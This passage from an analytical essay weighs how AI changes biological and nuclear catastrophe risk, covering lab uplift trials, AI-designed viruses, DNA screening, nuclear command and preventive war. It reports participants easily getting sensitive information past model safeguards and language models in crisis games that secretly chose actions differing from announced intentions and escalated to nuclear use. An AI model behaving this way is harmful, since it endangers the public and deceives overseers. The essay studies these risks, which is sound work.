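Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). That difference is well within chance. With only nine successes in total, though, the trial could hardly have detected anything except a very large effect. Its 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. At the upper end, success would rise from 6.6% to about 17%, a gain of roughly the ten points that Righetti's scenario assumes. (The trial's tasks aren't the same as making influenza, so this is only a rough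 comparison.)

The secondary results mostly favour the AI group. In that group, 68.8% of people grew and maintained human cells, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical one an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but overall a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

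The panel that Parry and colleagues describe had predicted a much larger effect. Its median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters expected 8% and 16%.

Yet learning the result barely changed their view of the danger. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was probably small partly because novices with chatbots account for only some of that risk, which also includes laboratory accidents, and partly because people will have much better models in 2028.

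The same panel said its median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group finished and only 5% of the internet group did, and to 1.3% if half of the participants finished. But the panel expected only 7% of an AI group to finish in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Forecasters had expected AI's progress on the virology test to come years later than it did, and had greatly overestimated how well participants would do in the laboratory, so it's hard to know whether these numbers are too high or too low.

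### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices complex biological problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had also attempted. The models often did even better alone, so the novices weren't using them to their full ability. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which casts doubt on forecasts that assume safeguards work.

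AI can supply knowledge, but laboratory work may also require what biologists call tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found another problem in the Active Site participants' notebooks and conversations with AI.

In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which can be done entirely on a computer, and then join them in the lab. In the AI group, 29 people used a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis implied about half that success rate, which made the lab work look like the obstacle. It counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

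The models had often given incorrect advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better. The 29 participants may have been more capable than the others anyway, so good advice might not have raised the others to 41%. Still, some of the seemingly permanent barrier was due to faults in the models of the time.

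Some scientists doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), by contrast, stresses how much manual work remains even when AI helps with the biology. Automation could reduce that work. Turner (2026) describes one example in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*: AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still had to prepare its chemicals and fix breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved no cells or animals, so AutoDNA doesn't show that a novice could do anything dangerous with such a system.

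The Active Site trial is already out of date, because four new frontier models came out during its eight weeks. Righetti, who helped run the trial, wrote a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposing to repeat such trials about twice a year. The first one cost $1.9 million, roughly what developers of leading biology tests spend, and Righetti thinks trials are held back by a shortage of people who can run them. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described greater help from newer models as something future trials could find.

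### Trained scientists

Experts need less help than novices to do something dangerous, but trials with experts are harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at new research is harder to measure than success at following an established procedure. Most of the evidence on how much AI helps experts comes from AI companies instead.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases involving its Claude models, three about virus research and two about toxins. The users were working scientists who had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions, and the company doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. One applicant had Claude draft an entire grant proposal for virus research in about an hour. In a bird flu case, the safeguards limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly helped analyze data and plan studies.

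These cases show that scientists linked to foreign states want to use American AI for sensitive biology, but they give little evidence of how much the AI helps them. Anthropic says the cases aren't evidence that Claude is making biological attacks imminent. It searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

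Anthropic says that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give meaningful help to a sophisticated user doing dangerous research, but that it can no longer offer the same assurance about its current models. It has therefore restricted biological questions more tightly on its newest models. The restrictions have limits. After Anthropic banned one service, its operators were back within days and began using more permissive models for the requests that Claude would refuse.

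Much of this research could lead to vaccines or painkillers as easily as to weapons, so someone has to decide which requests to refuse. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have*, quotes the computer scientist John Thickstun, who is uneasy that companies make these decisions for society without democratic oversight. At least two of the cases involved gain-of-function research, which people also want to slow, so faster AI can mean faster research of the kind that the U.S. government has stopped funding.

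### Viruses designed by AI

Researchers at Stanford used an AI model called Evo to write complete genomes for new viruses, and published the work in *Science* in August 2026. According to Futurism's *Going Viral*, the researchers tested 302 designs and 16 produced working viruses, some of them deadlier to bacteria than the natural version.

According to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, the viruses infect only the bacterium *E. coli* and are more than 90% similar to existing ones. The model hadn't trained on viruses that infect plants or animals. But these precautions were largely voluntary, and the model is open-source. Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND told Scientific American that nobody knows whether a model would need data on influenza to recreate the 1918 strain, or could work it out from viruses in general. If it doesn't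 need that data, keeping dangerous data out of training won't be enough.

The work shows that AI can design a working virus, but not that it can design one that spreads between people, evades their immune systems and kills them, which is much harder to achieve and to test.

Kaelber (2026), who researches how viruses jump between species, says in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in ways that could matter, such as helping them evade drugs. He also says that the tools can't invent a virus from nothing, and that nobody can make one without access to the biological supply chain. He considers the most important improvement to be the rise in the share of designs that work. For proteins designed to attach to a particular target, that share rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025, so a small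 team can now find a working design by testing a few candidates instead of thousands.

Kaelber names Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, two AI experts who have worked on synthetic viruses, among the biologists who dismiss the threat. The sceptics he describes argue that designing viruses is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best humans can do, and that producing the result would take too much expertise for attackers. Kaelber thinks this view breeds complacency. The Active Site results support the sceptics' claim about production. Their claim about design looks weaker, because an attacker doesn't need to surpass the best virologists if AI can bring somebody much less skilled up to that level.

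Kaelber also doubts that slowing frontier chatbots would prevent biological threats, because the important design tools are separate systems. This objection weakens any case for slowing AI in which biosecurity is a main benefit, but it will matter less if general AI agents become good at choosing and running those tools.

### What AI does for defence

Kaelber expects AI biology to deliver cures before harms, and thinks the best defence against AI-designed viruses is the ability to counter pandemics of viruses we already know. Most of that defence, such as detecting outbreaks and producing vaccines, works the same way whether a pathogen came from an animal market or an attacker. AI can help with all of it. In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina says AI is changing both everyday public health work and the systems that watch for new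 diseases. AI-designed viruses could also attack antibiotic-resistant bacteria or carry gene therapies into the body.

Gavi's *AI-designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points to several places to intervene, including the AI models, the sale of synthetic DNA and the monitoring of outbreaks. The sale of DNA is an especially useful place to intervene because most people who want to build a virus have to buy some. Many suppliers voluntarily check their orders. In 2025 Microsoft found that AI-generated sequences for toxic proteins could get past those checks, and quickly released software patches that reduced the problem. Defenders found this weakness themselves, but they can't count on doing so every time.

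Designing viruses and vaccines faster may help attackers more than defenders. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise it until December. AI could shorten that wait by improving trials or manufacturing, but a vaccine also has to reach billions of people, while an attacker may need to release a virus only once. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues for building layers of defence before AI-enabled weapons are shown to work.

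### Why a deadly epidemic is not an existential risk

None of the annual figures above measures the chance of human extinction, or even of a global catastrophe. The threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is 8,000 times the toll of an epidemic that kills 100,000. Righetti expects an attack that becomes an epidemic to kill about 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Even the top of that range is only about an eightieth of the threshold.

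Comparing the experts' 1.5% a year with a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI therefore requires an estimate of how likely an epidemic that has killed 100,000 people is to kill vastly more. Without that estimate, the fact that 1.5% a year adds up to about 10% over seven years doesn't show that seven years of biological risk are as bad as the risk from AI.

The 2022 tournament allows a crude estimate of how often a human-caused epidemic would become a global catastrophe or end humanity. A 0.3% annual risk of such an epidemic adds up to about 21% by 2100. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of a global catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 0.8% and the risk of extinction at 0.01%. Dividing those forecasts by 21% implies that about one human-caused epidemic in 26 would become a global catastrophe and about one in 2,000 would end humanity. The tournament's experts gave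 forecasts of 3% and 1%, which imply one in 7 and one in 21.

| If AI adds 1.2 percentage points a year to the risk of an epidemic | Using superforecasters' estimates | Using experts' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk of global catastrophe per year | 0.05 points | 0.17 points |
| Added risk of extinction per year | 0.0006 points | 0.06 points |

The two extinction figures differ by a factor of 100, so we can't use them to determine how much AI adds to existential risk through biology. Both are far below the one percentage point by which McAleese guessed a year of alignment research would reduce the risk from AI itself.

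Expected deaths lead to a similar conclusion. Righetti's scenario adds 12,000 a year, about as many as occur worldwide every two hours. Someone who accepts Bostrom's hopes for medicine won't delay superintelligence to prevent these deaths, but they would easily justify the cost of screening DNA orders.

This conversion assumes that AI makes epidemics more frequent but not worse. That is plausible for novices who copy a known virus, but design tools might make epidemics worse too. Expected deaths in Righetti's estimate rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year when it includes an AI that helps attackers find new viruses with epidemic potential. An existential catastrophe would require a pathogen that reached nearly everyone and killed nearly all of them, or left the survivors unable to recover. Skilled teams with good design tools seem more likely to produce one than novices with chatbots, but the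 largest trial tested novices.

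## How could AI change the risk of nuclear war?

Governments can already kill hundreds of millions of people with nuclear weapons, so AI matters here mainly because it could change the chance that a war starts. It might expose hidden weapons, mislead the people who decide whether to launch, or help attackers break into command systems. A government might also conclude that it must strike before a rival gains a decisive advantage from AI.

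### Finding hidden weapons

If a country can still retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, its enemies have a strong reason not to launch one. This ability, which strategists call a secure second strike, depends largely on submarines that are hard to find and mobile missiles carried on trucks. If AI could locate these weapons, an attacker might hope to destroy them all, and the other side might launch early in a crisis for fear of losing them.

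A disarming attack would have to work almost perfectly. pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* examines the steps involved, including finding the submarines and mobile launchers, hitting them precisely and shooting down surviving missiles. If an enemy has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of sinking each one, the attacker sinks all ten only 35% of the time. To sink all ten 95% of the time, the attacker would need a 99.5% chance against each. The chances may not be independent, though, because a sensor that can find one submarine can probably find the others.

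The evidence on submarines is fairly reassuring for now. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, offered a real but small improvement in detection. Stefanick (2025) expects protection to improve faster than the threats, keeping missile submarines reliable for at least 20 years. Horowitz (2026) testified that China wants to challenge American undersea power but does not yet have the capacity, and called these conclusions tentative because so little information is public.

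These judgements might no longer hold if AI did most of the world's research. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first, but much cheaper interceptors would change that.

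But the country under threat could use AI too, and it has other ways to retaliate. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mentions coastal torpedoes, stealth bombers and bombs smuggled into the enemy's territory in advance. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. They reply that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to launch in a crisis.

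### Warning and advice

Militaries already use some AI in nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* reports that the American system has more than 200 components and that simpler forms of AI help to run parts of it, including early-warning sensors. Tools that advise commanders may follow. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that AI improves strategic warning and speeds up decisions, but also creates vulnerabilities that could lead to unintended escalation.

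Faster analysis can give leaders more time to decide. If missiles will land in ten minutes and AI checks the warning in one minute instead of five, a president gains four minutes to think. The danger arises if commanders launch sooner instead of using the extra time, or if AI also lets the enemy attack faster.

More accurate warning can also backfire. In simplified form,

yearly risk of a mistaken launch = false alarms per year × chance that leaders act on one

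Suppose there is one serious false alarm every ten years and a 1% chance that leaders act on it. The risk is 0.1% a year. If AI cuts false alarms to one a century, the risk falls to 0.01%. But if leaders come to trust the system so much that they would act on 20% of its false alarms, the risk rises to 0.2%, double what it was before. (All these numbers are made up.)

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, has warned that using AI to combine data from many sources "may create false confidence" in what leaders think they know (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, 2026). It is hard to test how much this matters. The Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole command system during a real crisis, and recommends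 precaution.

### Attacks on command systems

AI could help an attacker find flaws in software or deceive the people who operate it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) is particularly worried about AI-enabled attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security.

An intrusion into a country's systems makes war more likely only if it changes someone's decision. Rendall and colleagues describe a country that enters a confrontation without knowing that a rival has already compromised its systems, so both sides expect to win. A country that discovers an intrusion, or wrongly suspects one, might launch while it still can because it fears losing the ability to order retaliation.

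There is little public evidence because governments don't publish the weaknesses of their nuclear command systems. AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws, so its effect depends on whether attackers or defenders find them first and whether the military can replace old equipment quickly.

### Striking before a rival wins

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks from AI. If a government believes AGI would let a rival take control of everyone else, it has a reason to attack before the rival succeeds. That reason is stronger if the rival can't credibly promise not to use its advantage.

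Before launching a nuclear attack to stop a rival's AI project, a government would have to believe that the rival was close to success, that the attack would stop the project, and that nuclear war was better than risking domination. Suppose it sees a 50% chance of being dominated if it does nothing, and is sure that an attack would work. Starting a nuclear war makes sense only if domination would be more than twice as bad as the war. But if the government thinks that bombing the rival's data centres with conventional weapons has a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war, it might do so even if domination were only a quarter as bad as that war. A limited attack that escalates therefore seems a more likely route to nuclear war than a deliberate nuclear strike.

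Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain complete domination. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, two national security specialists whom Luisa Rodriguez interviewed in November 2025, argue that AI can't give a country total dominance while its rivals can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack. If they are right, a country with hidden nuclear-armed submarines also has less reason to start a preventive war, because it could still deter an invasion after losing the AI race. But AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so governments may misjudge how far ahead a rival is and how much the lead matters.

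### Does the threat of shared ruin stop a race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025, revised May 2026) uses game theory to argue that the danger of an AI catastrophe doesn't deter a reckless AI race, even though mutual destruction is supposed to deter nuclear attack. The model is about deploying AGI first, not launching a nuclear strike.

Two identical players can each deploy AGI. It works safely with probability π and is then worth *V*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*, whoever deployed it. Deployment costs *I*, and the loser gets a share *S* of the benefits. The payoffs are

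first to deploy: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Each player prefers to go first when

*V* > *I* ÷ [(1 − 2*S*)π]

But going first is worth more than nothing only when

*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] ÷ [(1 − *S*)π]

Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region". There, each player deploys to avoid coming second, even though deployment has a negative expected value. For example, when *I* is 1, π is 50%, *S* is zero and *D* is 10, players deploy once *V* exceeds 2, although *V* would have to exceed 12 to justify the risk. If *D* is 100 instead, *V* would have to exceed 102 to justify the risk, but players still deploy once it exceeds 2.

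Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back can expect to survive. If π is now the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, the prize would have to exceed 12 or 102 to justify an attack, so greater destruction does deter. Deterrence weakens if AI makes a disarming strike more likely to succeed. With *D* at 100, raising π from 50% to 90% lowers the prize needed from 102 to about 12.

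The result for AGI depends heavily on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy anyway and just as dangerously. If there were instead a 10% chance that the rival would also hold back for good, then with *D* at 100 the threshold for deployment would rise from 2 to 12. The threshold would also increase with *D*, so the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan acknowledges other work in which cooperation can be stable before a race begins, but treats the rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way.

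Sharing the benefits would also help, because the reason to hurry disappears as *S* approaches one half. Monitoring can reassure both sides early on, but a trailing country that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system of its own. A nuclear-armed country could also attack, an option that Tan's model leaves out.

### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models act when they play national leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 crisis games against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more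 violent one to imitate accidents.

| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The 14% for GPT-5.2 comes from two games in which the accident rule turned a lesser action into all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

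Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8% and 23% of its answers, but chose to use them in under 2%.

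GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. Payne counted games, which averaged about 16 turns, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Even so, a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would lead to it in only about 28% of 16-turn games. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from playing a long contest against an opponent that keeps escalating.

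The answers also varied between attempts and with the country being advised, which should worry anyone relying on them. On 24% of escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. On average, models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may partly reflect the countries' real policies.

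These experiments tell us little about what a president would do. A language model has no family or city to lose, and Payne's games had winners. Jensen and colleagues offered a fixed list of choices, whereas real leaders can consult allies or ask for more information. Their study also had no human answers for comparison. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that leaders in a crisis often need to slow things down until people are calmer. The experiments are better evidence about AI as an adviser. An officer who asks a model for a recommendation could get a conflicting one by asking again.

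### Promises to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list all but Israel and North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* sets out the statements. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together in November 2024, and the Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026. Russia supports human control but opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't define it.

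The nuclear states have not agreed on definitions and are not discussing how to enforce the principle of human control. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on them to ensure human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear states had boycotted the conference.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to hand launch decisions to machines, and that AI raises the risk through arms racing and human miscalculation. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that governments won't delegate. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and a weaker country that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might want something similar. In either case, promising that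 a human will decide does not ensure that the human has accurate information or enough time.

### How large is the effect?

None of these studies estimates how much AI changes the probability of nuclear war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, partly because of AI, but the clock doesn't measure probability. Forecasts of nuclear risk up to 2100 presumably include some effect from AI, but they don't separate it from other causes.

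The superforecasters' estimate of nuclear risk works out at about 0.05 percentage points a year. If AI doubled that risk, it would add another 0.05 points, roughly what it might add through engineered epidemics on the superforecasters' figures. If AI raised nuclear risk by a tenth, it would add only 0.005 points and matter much less in the comparison. Nobody has shown which of these increases is closer to the truth.

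AI could also reduce the risk of nuclear war. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists more confident warning, stronger deterrence and new forms of cooperation among the possible benefits. Rendall and colleagues add that AI might help monitor arms control agreements and make decisions less emotional. Some of these benefits also carry risks, since a system that can count a rival's mobile missiles to verify a treaty can also help target them.

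### What slower frontier AI would change

A slowdown at the companies that build frontier AI would affect some of these dangers much more than others.

| Danger | What a slowdown would delay | What it would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden weapons | AI-driven research into new sensors and cheap missile defence | Military sonar processing and satellites |
| Misleading warning or advice | More persuasive and capable advisers | AI in existing sensors, and today's unreliable models |
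| Cyberattack on command | Better automated hacking | Current tools and skilled government hackers |
| Preventive war over AI | The moment when a rival seems about to win | Existing rivalry and mistrust |

The risk of preventive war provides the strongest case for slowing AI, because one side fears the progress of frontier AI itself. But whether a slowdown reduces that risk depends on its terms. If only the leading country slows down, its rival has less reason to attack, but the leader may start to fear being overtaken. If both agree to stop and neither can check on the other, each may suspect a secret project. A government that threatened to bomb data centres to enforce the agreement could also cause the war it wanted to prevent.

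Where militaries use AI for warning and advice, a slowdown would help mainly by giving them time to test their systems, and they might not use that time. They could keep connecting today's models to nuclear command during a pause in commercial AI development. Rules on what militaries may connect, and how they must test it, would address that danger directly without requiring any company to stop training new models.

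## Is it better to slow AI or to guard what AI makes dangerous?

A pandemic made possible by AI can count as an AI disaster, a biological one or both, and the choice can change which field looks more dangerous. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe over a century is 3% from AI with no pathogen involved, 2% from pathogens made with AI's help, and 2% from pathogens made without AI.

| Where the AI-enabled pandemics go | AI | Biology | Sum |
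|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| Under biology | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| Under both | 5% | 4% | 9% |

The total danger is the same in every row, but AI is the larger source in one of the first two rows and biology is the larger source in the other. The bottom row adds up to 9% because it counts the shared 2% twice. In that row, AI accounts for 71% of the total danger and biology for 57%, which add up to about 129%.

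Shares like these are fine individually but shouldn't be added together, because a disaster can have several necessary causes. A pandemic might require a model that gives good advice, a company that sells the DNA and a vaccine that arrives too late. If changing any one of those would have prevented the pandemic, each is responsible for all of it, and their shares add up to 300%. So although Wave 9's experts assigned 67% of catastrophic risk to AI under rapid progress, other causes can still account for more than 33%.

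A funder can ask how much risk a measure would remove, given what others are already doing, without settling who is to blame.

### What slowing adds once safeguards work

The 2025 survey of biology experts, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, has enough numbers to try this comparison. The table uses the median expert's estimates of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic if AI can enable half of all non-experts to make influenza.

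| Measure | Risk before | Risk after | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the AI capability, with no safeguards | 1.25% | 0.3% | 0.95 |
| Adopt safeguards, with the capability present | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.85 |
| Prevent the capability, with safeguards already working | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1 |

(The survey's better-known figure of 1.5% belongs to a different scenario, in which AI matches top virologists on a test. Putting it in the table would raise the first two results to 1.2 and 1.1 points, but the 0.4% wasn't an answer to that scenario.)

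Slowing AI would remove 76% of this risk by itself, and safeguards alone would remove 68%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the two approaches remove some of the same risk, so a donor who added them would overestimate the benefit of funding both. Once the safeguards work, preventing the AI capability removes only about a ninth as much risk as it would without them.

This result depends on several assumptions, some of them shaky. The table subtracts one median from another, which can be misleading. Suppose three experts think safeguards would cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.4%, from 1.25% to 0.3%, and from 4% to 3.9%. The median falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, a drop of 0.85 percentage points, but two of the three experts expect a drop of only 0.1 percentage points.

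The last row is also calculated as if safeguards don't reduce the original 0.3%. They probably do, since checking DNA orders can stop an attacker who never used AI. If safeguards cut it to 0.15%, preventing the capability as well would remove 0.25 percentage points instead of 0.1.

The safeguards also have to last. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from a Washington think tank, warns that users can already get around protections in biological design tools and that screening against lists of known threats will probably miss some AI-generated sequences. If safeguards hold with probability *q* and otherwise achieve nothing, then

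points removed by preventing the capability = 0.1 + 0.85 × (1 − *q*)

If the safeguards have a 90% chance of holding, that is about 0.19 points, and if they have a 50% chance, it is about 0.53. Doubts about safeguards can therefore restore a good part of the case for slowing.

Using several safeguards at once can make failure less likely. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) matches possible measures to the steps an attacker would have to take, then ranks them by feasibility and impact. Its seven priorities include removing dangerous information from models, filtering what design tools accept and produce, paying people who find safety flaws, and improving disease surveillance. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends licensed auditors for frontier models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, including private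 ones. These measures would leave most AI research alone, so they would sacrifice very little of the medical progress that would be lost in a general slowdown.

Freely downloadable models are a bigger difficulty, because the experts assumed that companies would have to keep frontier models proprietary. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and try to train away its refusals. DNA screening would still help, but the experts assumed both kinds of protection when they estimated 0.4%. A rule against publishing weights would also slow part of AI, because it would delay everyone's access to the capability, so the table's distinction between slowing and guarding is less clear than it looks.

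### Using a delay to build the safeguards

Slowing AI and building safeguards are alternatives only if the safeguards already exist. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator who limits how far a technology can spread while learning whether it is harmful. In an extension, people can also make a harmful technology safe, at a rate that stays the same or falls as the technology grows. Waiting then gives the regulator time to learn more and other people time to reduce the harm.

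Suppose a government needs two years to pass a screening law and get it working, and the dangerous capability would otherwise arrive tomorrow. Delaying the capability for those two years removes about 1.9 percentage points of epidemic risk. A delay of the same length once the law is working removes about 0.2 points. A pause therefore removes more than nine times as much risk before the safeguards are working as after, provided that somebody builds them. If a released model already has the capability, slowing the next model removes none of this risk.

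### Developing the protection first

Differential technology development turns this point about timing into a general policy. Bostrom proposed it in 2002, in a passage that Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) quotes and criticises line by line. Bostrom thought that people probably couldn't prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how fast different technologies developed and perhaps in what order. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, the proposal was originally an alternative to the view that all technological progress should slow down.

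Twenty years later, in *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues tried to turn the idea into something a research funder could use. They revised the preprint in 2023 to say that the approach is one way to find policies and doesn't replace broader governance. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version, changed the name but kept the main proposal, which is to delay or halt technologies that raise risk and advance three kinds that lower it. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, explains the three kinds in a book chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. The table's last column applies them to AI.

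| Kind of technology | How it lowers risk | Sandberg's examples | In the case of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Carbon capture at power plants; code locks on nuclear weapons | Alignment; training models to refuse dangerous requests |
| Defensive | Limits the harm and leaves the risky technology as it is | Seat belts and airbags | DNA screening; faster vaccines |
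| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power; replacements for chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Specialised medical AI in place of superintelligence |

The nuclear locks show how a safety technology can disappoint. The U.S. military resented them and was slow to install them, and Sandberg notes that officers may even have set the codes to all zeros. He concludes that security added late often does little, which is a reason to develop it before the weapon or the model is in use.

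Early subsidies for solar modules, which were then uncompetitive, eventually helped make them cheap, because their price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped. Evidence from the Montreal Protocol, which restricted ozone-damaging chemicals, suggests that slowing one technology can also speed up another. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* compares patents on substitutes for those chemicals with patents on similar molecules that had nothing to do with the ozone layer. After governments signed the protocol, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, which counts against the common claim that industry already had the alternatives ready.

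### When the approach can work

There are two conditions. People must be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects, and to change its timing relative to other technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues, who set these conditions, claim only that both are "sometimes viable".

Sandberg says that foresight is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than a chemical one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. The danger of experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily is similarly obvious. It also helps if the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, as cars did, because people can watch what happens and respond.

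Controlling a dangerous technology is harder than advancing a protective one because it requires more agreement among developers. Sandbrink and colleagues, quoted in the forum post *Thinking Out Loud*, write that delaying a technology or making it safer may be difficult unless one developer or a few coordinating ones lead the field. If five companies each have an independent 30% chance of going ahead with something dangerous, the chance that all five hold back is only 17%. If five funders each have an independent 30% chance of paying for a useful vaccine, the chance that at least one does is 83%. Sandberg sees this asymmetry as a reason to concentrate on speeding up protection, and adds that researchers welcome new money much more readily than restrictions.

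But money can't speed up everything. Sandberg thinks it works best in neglected fields, or where researchers can improve a tool that already exists. The new technology must also act fairly directly on the danger. Encryption that resists quantum computers meets these conditions well, since engineers know roughly which codes a future quantum computer would break and can replace them beforehand.

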